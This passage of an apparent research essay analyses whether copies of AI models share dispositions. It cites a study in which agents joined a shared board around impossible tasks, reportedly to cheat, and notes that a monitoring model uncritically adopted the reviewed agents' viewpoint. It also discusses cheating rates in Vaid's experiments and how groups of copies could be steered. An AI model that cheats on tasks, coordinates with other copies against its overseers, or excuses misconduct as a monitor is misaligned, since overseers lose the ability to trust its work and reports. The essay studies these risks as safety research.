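Agents didn't need identical weights to join, either. About 5% of those involved were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. This may be a general problem with using one copy of a model to monitor another. If the copies share a disposition to excuse certain conduct, adding more of them as monitors won't help much.

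An experiment could separate the effects of shared dispositions and shared context by giving copies of several different models the same impossible tasks and message board. The situation would explain most of the behaviour if all the models joined at similar rates, but dispositions would matter more if one model's copies joined and another's refused. Vaid's experiments are closer to this design, and they show that what an agent reads can change its behaviour completely, though how much it changes depends on the model.

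### What to expect if dispositions become more or less invariant

The three possibilities below make different predictions about groups of copies. Researchers could check them by comparing how often two copies agree in the same context with how often they agree in different contexts.

**If all dispositions become more stable across contexts**, copies in different contexts would come to agree as often as copies in the same context. The few copies that act differently would be spread randomly across users and tasks. Testing one copy thoroughly would reveal a lot about the rest, but a harmful disposition that the tests missed would also appear across the copies at once. Copies would still compete if each was disposed to serve its own user. They would pursue one aim without negotiating only if they were all disposed to bring about the same outcome.

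**If context-dependence rises while noise falls**, copies would agree almost perfectly in the same context and disagree sharply across contexts, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it saw different records. They would divide by user, role or what they had read, and a single message could sway most of a group in a few hours. Copies in separate conversations would be less likely to pursue a hidden common plan, but a connected group would be easier to steer, whether by an honest agent, a cheating one or an outsider.

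**Only some dispositions become invariant.** Some developers are aiming for this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows a company to have Claude play a character with another name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp", but not to have it abandon its core principles. If the training works, copies will differ in manner, tasks and whose interests they serve, but agree on a small set of rules. Across contexts, they would agree often on questions covered by those rules and much less often on others, so an average over all questions would hide the difference.

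Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat in Vaid's experiments fits this prediction, but 84 cases are too few to show how firm such a rule is. With no cheating in 84 independent cases, the true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 copies would produce about 35 cheats for the others to see.
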